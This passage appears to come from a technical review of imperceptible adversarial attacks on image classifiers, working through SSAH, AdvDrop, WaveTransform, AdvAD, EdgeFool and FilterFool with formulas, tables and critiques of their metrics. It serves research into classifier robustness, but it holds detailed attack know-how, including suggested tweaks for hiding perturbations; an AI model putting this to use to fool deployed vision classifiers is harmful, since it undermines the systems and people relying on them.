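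Comparing these methods requires a measure of smoothness. Duhme and colleagues found no established one for adversarial perturbations and proposed three. Two compare the perturbation with smoothed copies of itself, and the third predicts each value from the values and slopes around it. None of them uses the original picture, so a jump in the perturbation at a roofline counts as much as the same jump in the sky. To test an attack guided by the picture, one could weight the difference in perturbation between neighbouring pixels by their link in the graph, so that only changes between similar pixels count heavily.

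## Confining the change to fine detail with wavelets

Graph smoothing makes similar neighbouring pixels change together, whereas wavelet methods let neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions, as long as the average of each small group stays nearly the same. The picture keeps its large shapes and shading, and only its finest detail changes.

### Splitting a block into coarse and fine parts

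A wavelet transform rewrites a picture as a coarse version plus the detail that the coarse version lacks. The Haar wavelet, the simplest kind, works on blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. For a block with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ below them, it computes

$$\begin{aligned}LL&=\tfrac12(a+b+c+d)&\qquad LH&=\tfrac12(a+b-c-d)\\HL&=\tfrac12(a-b+c-d)&HH&=\tfrac12(a-b-c+d)\end{aligned}$$

$LL$ is the coarse part, equal to twice the block's average. The other three are the detail parts. $LH$ compares the two rows, $HL$ the two columns, and $HH$ the two diagonals. The transform loses no information. For example, adding all four parts and halving the sum gives $a$ back.

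The table uses the block (100, 102; 98, 104), where the semicolon separates the rows. It shows the block's four parts before any change, after adding the checkerboard (+4, −4; −4, +4), and after adding 4 to every pixel.

| Block | LL | LH | HL | HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 202 | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| With the checkerboard | 202 | 0 | −4 | 10 |
| With 4 added everywhere | 210 | 0 | −4 | 2 |

Both changes have an L2 size of 8 levels. The checkerboard goes entirely into $HH$ and leaves the coarse part unchanged, while the uniform change goes entirely into $LL$.

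### The low-frequency penalty

Luo and colleagues use this transform in an attack called SSAH, short for semantic similarity attack on high-frequency components. They rebuild the picture from $LL$ alone, which replaces every pixel in a block with the block's average. With $\phi(x)$ for the rebuilt picture, the penalty is

$$D_{lf}=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_1$$

The uniform change shifts four pixels of the rebuilt block by 4 levels each, so its penalty is 16, while the checkerboard's is zero. The restriction is mild because three of the four parts can still change. If the gradient were spread evenly over the four parts, an attack that left $LL$ unchanged would keep $\sqrt{3/4}$, or 87%, of its effect at the same L2 size.

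The penalty also depends on where the blocks begin. A checkerboard of 2 by 2 squares changes every block average if the squares line up with the blocks. If the checkerboard is shifted one pixel across and one down, it raises two pixels in each block and lowers the other two, so the averages stay the same and the penalty is zero. Similarly, an edge that runs between two blocks does not appear in the detail parts. "Fine detail" in this method therefore means variation inside a block, which only partly overlaps with edges and texture.

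### A loss that needs no class labels

The other half of SSAH replaces the usual classification loss with one based on the embedding $f(x)$, the list of values that a network's final layer turns into logits. Similar pictures tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions, so Luo and colleagues compare embeddings by cosine similarity.

The attack processes a batch of pictures together. Let $s_o$ be the similarity between the altered picture and its own original, and let $s_f$ be its similarity to the other picture in the batch that it resembles least. The basic loss is $[s_o-s_f]_+$, where the bracket again sets negative values to zero. Lowering this loss moves the altered picture away from its original and towards the least similar one. The attacker doesn't need to know the class of either picture, and the network doesn't need to have been trained on those classes. A targeted attack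 uses a picture of the target class in place of the least similar one. Batches of 32 and 10,000 pictures gave almost the same results.

Without further adjustment, this loss would keep changing the picture for longer than necessary. The full version adds two weights:

$$L_{SSA}=[\alpha s_o-\beta s_f]_+,\qquad \alpha=[s_o-m]_+,\qquad \beta=[1+m-s_f]_+$$

The weights are "self-paced", meaning that each one shrinks as its similarity approaches the desired value, so the attack concentrates on the similarity that is further from its desired value. The weights also make the attack stop sooner. If $s_f$ stays at 0.1, the loss without weights reaches zero only when $s_o$ has fallen to 0.10. With weights, it reaches zero when $s_o$ is 0.45 for the default margin $m=0.2$, and 0.61 for $m=0.4$.

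Stopping sooner keeps the change small, but the loss doesn't use the predicted label, so the attack can stop before the label changes. This probably explains why the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 82% at $m=0.4$, even without the low-frequency penalty.

The complete attack minimises

$$\lambda D_{lf}+L_{SSA}$$

with $\lambda=0.1$. It keeps pixel values valid with the same tanh substitution as Carlini–Wagner and takes 150 steps on CIFAR-10 or 200 on ImageNet. Neither term limits the size of a change in the detail parts. That change stays small only because the steps are small and the feature loss stops at zero.

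### Results as of 2022

Luo and colleagues judged the images partly by FID, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of an Inception network's features over two sets of images and is zero when both match. They also introduced LF, the average L2 size of $\phi(x)-\phi(x')$. The table gives results for untargeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, all four attacks succeeded on more than 98% of images.

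| Attack | CIFAR-10: L2 size | CIFAR-10: FID | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: L2 size | ImageNet: FID | ImageNet: LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.39 | 8.23 | 99.27% | 1.51 | 12.14 | 0.67 |
| PerC-AL | 0.86 | 9.58 | 98.78% | 4.35 | 11.56 | 1.59 |
| SSAH without the penalty | 0.29 | 5.73 | 98.56% | 2.34 | 4.63 | 1.05 |
| SSAH | 0.26 | 5.03 | 98.01% | 1.81 | 3.90 | 0.06 |

SSAH has by far the lowest FID on ImageNet, but little of that lead comes from wavelets. Without the wavelet penalty or the self-paced weights, its FID was 5.83, about half of PerC-AL's 11.56. The weights lowered it by another 1.20 and the penalty by 0.73, so the penalty accounts for about a tenth of SSAH's lead over PerC-AL.

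The LF score is an even weaker measure of visibility, because it measures almost exactly what the attack minimises. The attack's penalty is the L1 norm of $\phi(x)-\phi(x')$, and LF is the L2 norm of the same difference. Adding a checkerboard pattern of 100 intensity levels to the image would score zero on both, even though the pattern would be visible.

The comparison of L2 sizes has problems too. The Carlini–Wagner attack ran with $\kappa=40$, which makes it aim for a confident error, while SSAH does not. Carlini–Wagner still made smaller changes than SSAH on ImageNet and in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 (0.45 against 0.48). Some of the other ImageNet norms can't be right. Projected gradient descent has a reported L2 size of 55 under a limit of 8/255, but no change within that limit can exceed about 12 for a 224 by 224 pixel image.

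The averages also suggest that ordinary attacks already put most of their change into fine detail. Dividing the squared LF score by the squared L2 size gives the share of a perturbation that is coarse. This share is about 20% for Carlini–Wagner and for SSAH without the penalty, compared with 25% for random noise, which spreads evenly over the four parts. The penalty reduces it to about 0.1%.

### What keeps the change out of clear sky

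The penalty treats smooth and textured regions alike, although Luo and colleagues introduced it to move changes away from smooth regions, where people notice them. Adding the checkerboard to a patch of sky at level 200 gives (204, 196; 196, 204). The average is still 200, so the penalty is zero. It is also zero for the same change among leaves, where the change would be much harder to see.

The penalty does help by ruling out blotches and shifts in shading, because people see very fine variation less easily than coarse variation of the same strength. Enlarging the picture removes this advantage, because each square of the checkerboard then covers several screen pixels.

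In the examples that Luo and colleagues show, the penalty nevertheless changed where the perturbation fell. Changes had appeared on the object and in some smooth parts of the background, but with the penalty they gradually gathered at edges and in complex textures. The way the classifier responds to fine detail may explain this. If the background changes were mostly coarse, the penalty would remove them, and the attack would replace them with fine ones only where the classifier reacted to fine detail. A tester can check this by splitting the gradient into its four parts and comparing the detail parts in smooth and textured regions.

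The tanh substitution happens to protect some smooth regions. A step in the search variable changes a pixel of value $x$ in proportion to $2x(1-x)$, which is 0.5 for mid-grey and 0.18 at a value of 0.9. The same step therefore changes a white wall or an overcast sky about a third as much as a mid-grey surface, but a medium-blue sky gets much less protection.

None of the scores in the comparison measures how much of the change falls in smooth regions. An attacker could control this directly by dividing each change in a detail part by the original's detail value there plus a small constant, and using the result as a penalty. With a constant of 1, a change of 8 would have a penalty of 4 in sky with a detail value of 1, and about 0.2 among leaves with a detail value of 40.

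### Removing detail instead of adding it

*AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) attacks a picture by discarding information from it, much as JPEG compression does. It splits the picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size $q$. A strength of 23 stays at 23 when $q=1$, becomes 20 when $q=10$ and becomes 0 when $q=60$. Rounding can also strengthen a pattern, since 27 becomes 30 when $q=10$, but it always leaves the block with fewer possible values.

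The attack starts with every step size in the table at 1 and adjusts them, up to a limit, to fool the classifier. Ordinary rounding gives no useful gradient, because its output stays constant and then jumps. Duan and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that gradually approaches a staircase. In a test with a limit of 20, the change raised the success rate from 5% to 97%.

With the same limit, untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded on 98.6% of 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and on all of them with a limit of 100. At the higher limit, the image files were 36% smaller on average. The images were also closer to the originals than those made by projected gradient descent, as measured by LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features.

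The attack's success depends on which details it removes. When Duan and colleagues deleted all the high frequencies, the classifier still labelled 86.5% of the photographs correctly.

This method tends to leave clear sky free of grain because the fine patterns there have strengths close to zero, which round to zero. In a photograph of a penguin, the attack mainly removed detail from the richly textured body, although the classifier relied mostly on the head.

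But one of the 64 patterns is the block's overall brightness, and rounding its strength can make the blocks visible. This strength is 8 times the block's average level, after subtracting 128 to centre the values. Suppose two neighbouring blocks of sky have averages of 200 and 198, giving strengths of 576 and 560. Rounding to multiples of $q=60$ changes the strengths to 600 and 540, and the averages to 203 and 195.5. The difference grows from 2 levels to 7.5, along the straight border between the blocks. In *AdvAD*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) observed an obvious grid in AdvDrop's perturbations.

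A later attack, *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022), removes details of the original class and adds information from a picture of the target class.

### Attacking one part at a time

Restricting the change to fine detail makes most sense if classifiers are easy to fool with such changes. In *WaveTransform*, Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) compared the four wavelet parts. At each step, their attack applies the wavelet transform to the picture, moves the chosen parts in the direction of the gradient's sign, and inverts the transform. It then limits every pixel's change to 8/255. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after the attack on CIFAR-10, on small grey pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and on Tiny-ImageNet.

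| Parts the attack updates | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 87.9% | 75.3% |
| LL | 3.1% | 59.0% | 0.01% |
| LH | 7.1% | 78.5% | 0.01% |
| HL | 6.6% | 72.7% | 0.01% |
| HH | 13.8% | 80.6% | 0.54% |
| LH, HL and HH | 1.0% | 70.0% | 0.01% |
| All four | 0.2% | 58.4% | 0.01% |

Changing the coarse part alone was enough to defeat the classifiers on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and on all of these datasets it worked at least as well as changing any single detail part. On Fashion-MNIST it also worked better than changing all three detail parts together. Changing $HH$, which holds the checkerboard, was the least effective throughout. Classifiers are therefore vulnerable to changes in the coarse part as well as in fine detail, and the main reason to use fine detail is that the change is harder to see.

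The attack doesn't fully confine the change to the chosen parts. Each run starts by adding random noise, within the pixel limit, to all four parts. A run that updates only $HH$ leaves the noise in the other three, and limiting the pixels afterwards can also spread the change across the parts. Random noise of this size rarely fools a classifier, so it probably doesn't explain the low accuracies. Still, a tester who needs an attack that changes only fine detail should start from the unaltered picture.

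### Results in 2025 and 2026

SSAH no longer produces the smallest changes. Li and colleagues retested it on newer networks: ConvNeXt (a convolutional network), Swin (a transformer) and VisionMamba (which processes a picture as a sequence of patches). Their own attack, AdvAD, adds up a thousand very small changes guided by the classifier and does not restrict which frequencies they affect.

| Classifier | SSAH: success | AdvDrop: success | AdvAD: success | SSAH: L2 size | AdvAD: L2 size | SSAH: FID | AdvAD: FID |
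|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 99.7% | 2.65 | 1.06 | 4.48 | 2.42 |
| ConvNeXt | 84.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 2.24 | 1.49 | 3.04 | 5.07 |
| Swin | 96.3% | 97.2% | 100% | 2.41 | 1.19 | 2.57 | 1.70 |
| VisionMamba | 49.8% | 97.0% | 99.7% | 1.95 | 1.62 | 2.08 | 3.67 |

AdvAD spreads its perturbation fairly evenly over the picture. On ResNet-50 it changes a typical value by about 0.7 levels, compared with 1.7 for SSAH. An attack can therefore make its changes less visible by making them smaller everywhere instead of concentrating them in texture. SSAH had the lower FID on ConvNeXt and VisionMamba, but it failed most often on those two networks.

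These failures on newer networks may come from SSAH's settings rather than from its restriction to fine detail. Li and colleagues used the default settings, and the attack's stopping point depends on how similar a network's embeddings are to one another. A margin that suits ResNet-50 may stop the attack too early on VisionMamba. A fair retest would tune the margin for each network or continue the attack until the label changes.

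Tuning can also reverse the ranking of the attacks. In *DASH*, Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) tried several settings for each older attack against adversarially trained classifiers. On one such ImageNet classifier, Carlini–Wagner succeeded on 98.5% of pictures with an FID of 6.8, while AdvAD succeeded on 89.2% with an FID of 50. They didn't include SSAH or AdvDrop in this comparison. They also warn that FID is noisy when computed on small batches, so small differences mean little.

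Much of the newer frequency work aims at transfer to other classifiers, and some of it does not favour fine detail. *IDATA* (2026) does the opposite of SSAH by using the Haar wavelet to change only the low frequencies inside a diffusion model. Defences often clean the detail parts, which is one reason to avoid them, though *Trans-defense* (2025) found that simply deleting those parts also makes classifiers worse on unaltered pictures.

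Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, object to choosing a high or low band by hand. They describe a perturbation with a Gabor frame, a large set of small wave patterns that each have a position, a direction and a frequency. The set contains more patterns than the picture has pixels, so the patterns overlap. The attack raises the classification loss under the limit

$$\delta^\top M\,\delta\le\varepsilon^2$$

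where the matrix $M$ comes from the frame and gives less weight to patterns that largely repeat others. Images made for one ImageNet classifier fooled other classifiers 74.5% of the time on average. The figures were 33.6% for AutoAttack and 32.8% for a version of projected gradient descent that uses Fourier frequencies.

Kouni and colleagues matched the attacks by the volume of the permitted set of changes, but sets of equal volume can allow changes of different sizes. In two dimensions, a circle of radius 1 has the same area as an ellipse with half-axes of 10 and 0.1, but the ellipse allows a change ten times as large in one direction. Some of the gain in transfer may therefore come from larger changes. The matrix $M$ is the same for every picture, so the limit is no stricter in clear sky than among leaves. Kouni and colleagues report SSIM only for example images, so their results don't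 show that the changes are hard to see across the whole test set.

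## Training a small network to imitate a photo filter

EdgeFool and FilterFool each train a network to copy a filter's output and fool a classifier at the same time. Their pictures look edited because both attacks aim to look natural rather than hide their changes. EdgeFool's network copies a smoothing filter, and a fixed formula then uses the smoothed picture to strengthen fine detail. FilterFool's network copies the finished effect of a filter, such as darkening.

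### Smoothing by counting jumps

To strengthen detail, software first has to separate it from the large shapes. EdgeFool does this with L0 smoothing, a filter introduced by Xu, Lu and colleagues (2011), in *Image Smoothing via L0 Gradient Minimization*. For a single row of pixels with values $g$, the filter looks for the row $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_p(f_p-g_p)^2+\lambda\,c(f),\qquad c(f)=\#\{p:\ f_p\neq f_{p+1}\}$$

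The sum keeps $f$ close to the original. The count $c(f)$ is the number of places where neighbouring values differ, however large the difference, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each such jump.

Take the row (10, 12, 11, 50, 52, 51), which has an edge in the middle and slight texture on both sides, and let $\lambda=10$.

| Smoothed row | Squared error | Jumps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31, 31, 31, 31, 31, 31 | 2,404 | 0 | 2,404 |
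| 11, 11, 11, 51, 51, 51 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| 10, 11.5, 11.5, 51, 51, 51 | 2.5 | 2 | 22.5 |
| 10, 12, 11, 50, 52, 51 | 0 | 5 | 50 |

The row with a single jump has the lowest objective value for any $\lambda$ between 1.5 and 2,400. The texture disappears, but the edge keeps its full height because a jump of 40 levels is penalized no more than a jump of 1. A total variation loss with the same weight of 10 would reduce the edge's height, giving 12.7 on the left and 49.3 on the right.

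The filter counts the pixels whose colour differs from that of the next pixel across or down. Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so Xu and colleagues approximate it in rounds. Each round sets to zero every gradient whose squared length is at most $\lambda/\beta$, then computes the picture that best fits both the original and the remaining gradients. The number $\beta$ starts at $2\lambda$ and doubles each round until it reaches 100,000. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\lambda=0.02$, this takes 22 rounds. The first round removes nearly all gradients, and the last only very small ones.

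*Image Smoothing via Unsupervised Learning* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2018) shows that the filter creates false edges in areas that change gradually, such as a cloud. Suppose a row of 300 grey sky pixels brightens evenly from level 180 to level 220, and $\lambda$ is again 0.02. The objective is 0.80 if the row keeps its 40 one-level steps, 0.62 if the whole row is made flat, and only 0.10 if the row is divided into four flat bands. Because the filter favors the lowest value, it puts three jumps of 10 levels into a sky that had no edges.

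In *Image Smoothing via a Novel Adaptive Weighted L0 Regularization*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed a new version of L0 regularization because existing methods still often leave edges unclear and structures missing.

### Base and detail layers

The smoothed picture is the base layer. Subtracting it from the original leaves the detail layer, so the two add up to the original:

$$I=I_s+I_d$$

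In the row of six pixels, the base is (11, 11, 11, 51, 51, 51) and the detail is (−1, 1, 0, −1, 1, 0). Tripling the detail and adding it to the base gives (8, 14, 11, 48, 54, 51). The texture is stronger, while the edge stays in the same place at nearly the same height.

An ordinary blur would make a poor base because it would leave part of the edge in the detail layer. If each base value were the average of a pixel and its two neighbours, the base would be 24.3 and 37.7 on the two sides of the edge, and the detail would be −13.3 and 12.3. Tripling this detail would turn the original 11 and 50 into −16 and 75, which would appear as a dark line beside a bright one.

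L0 smoothing causes the opposite problem where it makes an edge steeper than it was. At each false edge in the sky, the base jumps up by 10 levels and the detail drops by 10, so the original picture shows no jump. Tripling the detail makes the drop 30 levels, and the sky suddenly darkens by 20 where it should be getting lighter. Xu and colleagues avoid this by blurring the sharpened edges of the base again before they magnify the detail, a step that EdgeFool's published method does not include.

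### A network for each picture

*EdgeFool* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) uses a convolutional network to produce the base layer. The network has seven convolutional layers with 24 channels each, which compute each output value as a weighted sum of the values in a 3 by 3 grid around it. A 1 by 1 layer then combines the 24 channels at each pixel into red, green and blue.

The grid points need not be adjacent. In a layer with dilation $d$, they lie $d$ pixels apart, so the layer extends the network's view by $d$ pixels on every side. The seven layers have dilations of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 1, which gives a field of view of

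$$1+2\,(1+2+4+8+16+32+1)=129$$

pixels in each direction. Without dilation it would be 15. The network also normalises the values in each layer. If it does this with averages over the whole picture, as is usual, pixels outside the field of view have a slight influence too.

The number of weights follows from the sizes of the layers:

$$3\cdot3\cdot3\cdot24+6\,(3\cdot3\cdot24\cdot24)+24\cdot3=31{,}824$$

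The normalisation and the last layer add a few hundred more weights, for a total of about 32,000. That is roughly one weight for every five values in a 224 by 224 pixel output, so the network, unlike most attacks, can't set each pixel freely. It isn't especially fast, because it applies nearly all its weights at each of the 50,176 pixels, which takes about 1.6 billion multiplications per pass.

The design comes from *Fast End-to-End Trainable Guided Filter* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2018), which lists smaller dilations that give a field of view of 67 pixels. Wu and colleagues trained their network on 2,500 photographs so that it could filter new ones quickly. EdgeFool instead trains a new network for every picture it attacks. Each network only has to work on one picture, but every attack requires a full training run.

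Training on one picture also affects how closely the network follows its target. Fan and colleagues compared a network trained on about 17,000 photographs with the same network trained on a single one. The single-picture network reached a much lower loss but produced false edges that the other network avoided. Their network minimised a smoothing objective directly instead of copying a filter's output, but the result suggests that EdgeFool's network may copy the false edges that L0 smoothing produces.

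### EdgeFool's loss and stopping rule

At each training step, the network produces a base layer $I_s$, the formula described below turns it into an enhanced picture, and the classifier computes that picture's logits $z$. The loss is

$$\alpha\,\|I_s-I_g\|^2+\Big(z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i\Big),\qquad\alpha=10$$

Here $I_g$ is the output of L0 smoothing and $y$ is the classifier's label for the original picture. The smoothing loss on the left keeps the network's base close to $I_g$. The margin loss on the right is the Carlini–Wagner difference for untargeted attacks. Training stops when the classifier's label changes and the smoothing loss is below 0.0005.

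This threshold only makes sense if the smoothing loss is an average over all values, although the formula shows a sum. A sum that small would mean a typical error of 0.015 levels, far too exact for such a small network. As an average, it means a typical error of

$$255\sqrt{0.0005}\approx5.7\ \text{levels}$$

Over the whole picture, this error has an L2 norm of 8.7, many times what a strong white-box attack needs. The stopping rule therefore allows a change in the base more than large enough to be adversarial.

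The losses also need careful balancing. At the threshold, the weighted smoothing loss is only 0.005, while the logits of two classes can easily differ by several units. The margin loss as printed has no lower limit, so training can keep raising the wrong class's score without ever bringing the base close enough to $I_g$. Someone who reimplements EdgeFool may have to cut the margin loss off at zero, as Carlini and Wagner do with $\kappa=0$, so that training can return to reducing the smoothing loss once the label is wrong.

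### Strengthening lightness only

EdgeFool converts the picture to CIELAB and changes only the lightness. The two colour channels keep their original values. With $L_s$ for the lightness of the base and $L_d$ for that of the detail, the new lightness is

$$L'=\left[100\,h\!\left(\tfrac{L_s-56}{100},\,1\right)+56\right]+100\,h\!\left(\tfrac{L_d}{100},\,15\right),\qquad h(a,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-ab}}-\frac12$$

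The curve $h$ is steep near zero and levels off farther away from it. Shamsabadi and colleagues took the curve and the constants 56, 1 and 15 from Fan and colleagues.

Consider a pixel with a lightness of 78, made up of a base of 76 and a detail of 2. Its detail becomes

$$100\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3}}-\frac12\right)\approx7.4$$

which is 3.7 times as strong. Larger details grow by a smaller factor. A detail of 20 becomes 45, and none can exceed 50.

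As printed, the formula also compresses the base, lowering it from 76 to about 61. The pixel's total lightness is then 68, so the pixel gets darker even though its positive detail has grown. Black would rise to 42 and white would fall to 67. The difference in lightness across an edge between 40 and 80 would shrink to a quarter of its original size, which would make the picture flat and gritty.

Neither the EdgeFool paper nor the FilterFool paper mentions a rescaling, but a simple one would prevent this. If the software multiplies each curve by a constant so that an input of 0.5 gives 0.5, the base stays at about 76 and the detail still grows to about 7.4. The printed constants could therefore produce two very different pictures, depending on whether the software rescales the curves. Anyone reproducing the attack or describing its contrast should first check the released code for a rescaling.

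In either case, the formula magnifies the network's errors. If the base is one unit too dark at some pixel, that unit becomes part of the detail layer, and the formula turns it into 3.7 units. At mid-grey, an error of 5.7 levels is about 2.2 units of lightness and would add about 8 units of detail. So the network can change the classifier's answer through small deviations in the base.

These deviations can also appear in smooth regions such as a clear sky, where an exact base would leave no detail to strengthen. The smoothing loss is averaged over the whole picture, so it gives these regions no extra weight. An attacker could weight errors there more heavily, for instance by using one of the edge maps from other attacks.

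### FilterFool copies the whole effect

For FilterFool, Shamsabadi and colleagues kept the network and changed what it learns. A filter turns the original picture $I$ into a filtered picture $I_e$. The network learns the filter's residual, which is the change the filter makes:

$$\delta_e=I_e-I$$

The network outputs the perturbation $\delta$, and the adversarial image is $I+\delta$. The attack needs only the filter's output and never computes a gradient through the filter, so any photo-editing program could supply the target.

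Shamsabadi and colleagues tested four filters. Linear detail enhancement multiplies the detail layer by a filter strength $\alpha$ and adds it to the original, so $\alpha=1$ doubles the detail. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the weight in EdgeFool's loss. Nonlinear detail enhancement uses EdgeFool's formula. The log transformation spreads out dark values and compresses bright ones. Gamma correction raises each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power $1/\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.5$, mid-grey falls from level 128 to 64, and with $\gamma=5$ it rises to 222.

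The log and gamma filters apply the same curve to every pixel, so a uniform sky stays uniform and edges stay in place, but the contrast at those edges can change a great deal. With $\gamma=0.5$, an edge between levels 20 and 40 becomes one between levels 2 and 6, which is much harder to see.

The instructions for *FilterFool*, the official code release from smartcameras, list nonlinear detail enhancement, gamma correction and the log transformation as options. A tester who wants linear detail enhancement has to add it.

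### The structure loss

The loss that ties the network to the filter has two parts:

$$\|\delta-\delta_e\|^2+\eta\,\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(\delta,\delta_e)\big),\qquad\eta=0.01$$

Squared error alone can leave artefacts in untextured regions, which is why FilterFool also uses SSIM. This score is a product of three factors:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(\delta,\delta_e)=\frac{2\mu\mu_e+c_1}{\mu^2+\mu_e^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma\sigma_e+c_2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_e^2+c_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\delta\delta_e}+c_3}{\sigma\sigma_e+c_3}$$

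Here $\mu$ and $\mu_e$ are the means of the two perturbations, $\sigma$ and $\sigma_e$ are their standard deviations, and $\sigma_{\delta\delta_e}$ is their covariance. The small constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ prevent division by zero. The factors compare mean, contrast and correlation, in that order.

Suppose the filter changes four values by (0, 2, 4, 2). The table compares this change with three that a network might produce, and omits the small constants.

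| Network's change | Summed squared error | Mean | Contrast | Correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 5, 3) | 4 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| (1, 1, 5, 1) | 4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| (0, 4, 8, 4) | 24 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.64 |

A uniform brightness shift and grain can have the same squared error, but here the grain has the lower SSIM. This makes SSIM useful for imitating a filter, because a slight brightness shift is less noticeable than grain.

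FilterFool computes these statistics once over the whole picture and all three colour channels. SSIM more often computes them in small windows and averages the results. A single global score is less sensitive to a local fault, such as a patch of grain in an otherwise clean sky.

Training stops when the label is wrong and the structure loss is below a threshold, or after 3,000 steps. The thresholds are 0.04 for detail enhancement, 0.003 for the log transformation and 0.0005 for gamma correction. If the squared error is again an average, these thresholds allow typical errors of about 51, 14 and 6 levels. The SSIM part of the loss can barely constrain detail enhancement, because an SSIM of zero would add only 0.01 to a loss that may reach 0.04.

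The detail-enhanced images were much closer to their targets than the threshold requires. The average SSIM between FilterFool's images and the ordinary filtered pictures was 0.97 to 0.99 for all four filters, whereas an error of 51 levels would give a far lower score. Observers usually saw no difference between FilterFool's images and the ordinary filtered ones.

### Forcing the label into another group

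ImageNet has 130 labels for dog breeds, and an attack that changes the label from one breed to another counts as a success by the usual measure. But it doesn't help an attacker who wants to hide that the photograph shows a dog.

Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore divide ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups:

| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Dogs | 130 |
| Other mammals | 88 |
| Birds | 59 |
| Reptiles, fish, amphibians | 60 |
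| Invertebrates | 61 |
| Food, plants, fungi | 63 |
| Devices | 172 |
| Structures, furnishing | 90 |
| Clothes, covering | 92 |
| Implements, containers, miscellaneous objects | 117 |
| Vehicles | 68 |

Let $G$ be the group that contains the original label. The semantic loss is

$$\sum_{i\in G}\max(z_i,0)-\max_{i\notin G}z_i$$

The loss sums all positive logits in the original group and subtracts the highest logit outside it. Minimising the loss lowers those positive logits and raises the highest one outside the group. Training adds this loss to the structure loss with equal weight.

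Suppose a picture has logits of 12 for beagle, 10 for foxhound, 6 for basset, −2 for poodle and 5 for tabby cat. EdgeFool's margin loss is $12-10=2$, and it drops below zero as soon as foxhound overtakes beagle. The semantic loss is $12+10+6-5=23$. If beagle falls to 9 and foxhound rises to 11, the label changes, but the semantic loss falls only to 21. Training has to continue until a class that isn't a dog, such as tabby cat, has the highest score.

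The results come from 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three for each label. The table gives the figures for ResNet-50, and FilterFool used nonlinear detail enhancement. The last column shows how often the true label was still among the classifier's five highest scores. For the original photographs, this figure was 90.6%.

| Attack | Label changes | Group changes | True label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
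| Repeated sign method | 100% | 40.5% | 48.2% |
| The same, aimed at the least likely label | 100% | 96.9% | 1.0% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 35.8% | 69.3% |
| EdgeFool | 98.1% | 37.4% | 84.0% |
| FilterFool | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |

EdgeFool nearly always changes the label, but the new label belongs to a different group in only 37% of pictures. Of 390 dogs, the classifier labelled 351 as another breed of dog. FilterFool changed the group every time.

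This difference comes from the loss, not the filter. When FilterFool used the ordinary margin loss, its labels also tended to stay within the original group. The repeated sign method, which uses no filter, does almost as well as FilterFool when it aims for the least likely label. FilterFool has a clearer lead on a stricter measure that covers the ten most likely labels. With linear detail enhancement, its group success rate is still 95%, against 58% for the sign method aimed at the least likely label.

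The groups are also rough. Many of the group changes that other attacks achieved were between devices and containers, which may not matter to someone protecting a photograph. Groups based on what the attacker wants to hide would be better.

The column for changed labels counts changes from the classifier's first answer, which was right for only 72.6% of the original pictures. After EdgeFool, ResNet-50 was right for 8.5% of pictures, although the attack left the label unchanged for only 1.9%. The attack therefore turned a wrong label into the correct one in at least 6.6% of all pictures. If success means that the final label is wrong, EdgeFool's success rate is 91.5%. The distinction hardly matters for FilterFool, because the classifier was right for only 0.6% of the pictures it altered.

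### What the filter does on its own

Strong filters can change a label without any attack. Shamsabadi and colleagues checked this by giving ordinary filtered pictures to ResNet-50:

| Filter | Labels changed by the filter alone |
|---|---|
| Log transformation | 6% |
| Nonlinear detail enhancement | 29% |
| Gamma correction, $\gamma=5$ | 39% |
| Linear detail enhancement, $\alpha=5$ | 51% |

FilterFool changed nearly all labels with every filter at every strength. For the log transformation, the filtered pictures and FilterFool's imitations both had an SSIM of 0.97 with the originals, but the filtered pictures changed 6% of labels and the imitations changed 100%. Most of FilterFool's success must therefore come from the small differences between its output and the filter's.

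The gamma and linear figures come from stronger filters than those in FilterFool's main results, which use $\gamma=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$. The two values of $\gamma$ also change brightness in opposite directions, so the 39% is weak evidence about the setting in the main results. Linear enhancement changed fewer labels at lower strengths, so the filter's own share at $\alpha=1$ is below 51%. The log and nonlinear figures don't have this problem.

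This control also raises doubts about whether the network is necessary. An attacker could instead apply an ordinary filter and then run a Carlini–Wagner attack on the result. The final picture would look like the filtered one, and the added perturbation could be very small, since that attack changes an unfiltered photograph very little. Shamsabadi and colleagues compare FilterFool with attacks on the original pictures but not with this combination, so it isn't clear whether training a network gives a more natural picture or a more effective attack than adding a perturbation after filtering. The network might help because its few weights make some kinds of pixel noise hard to produce, but the benefit would have to justify up to 3,000 training steps per picture.

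A stricter way to imitate a photo filter is to adjust the filter's own settings. Shamsabadi and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this kind, which changes a colour curve made of a few straight pieces. With four pieces that normally rise by 0.25 each, the attack might choose rises of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.25. A value of 0.6 lies two fifths of the way along the third piece, so it becomes

$$0.20+0.25+0.4\times0.30=0.57$$

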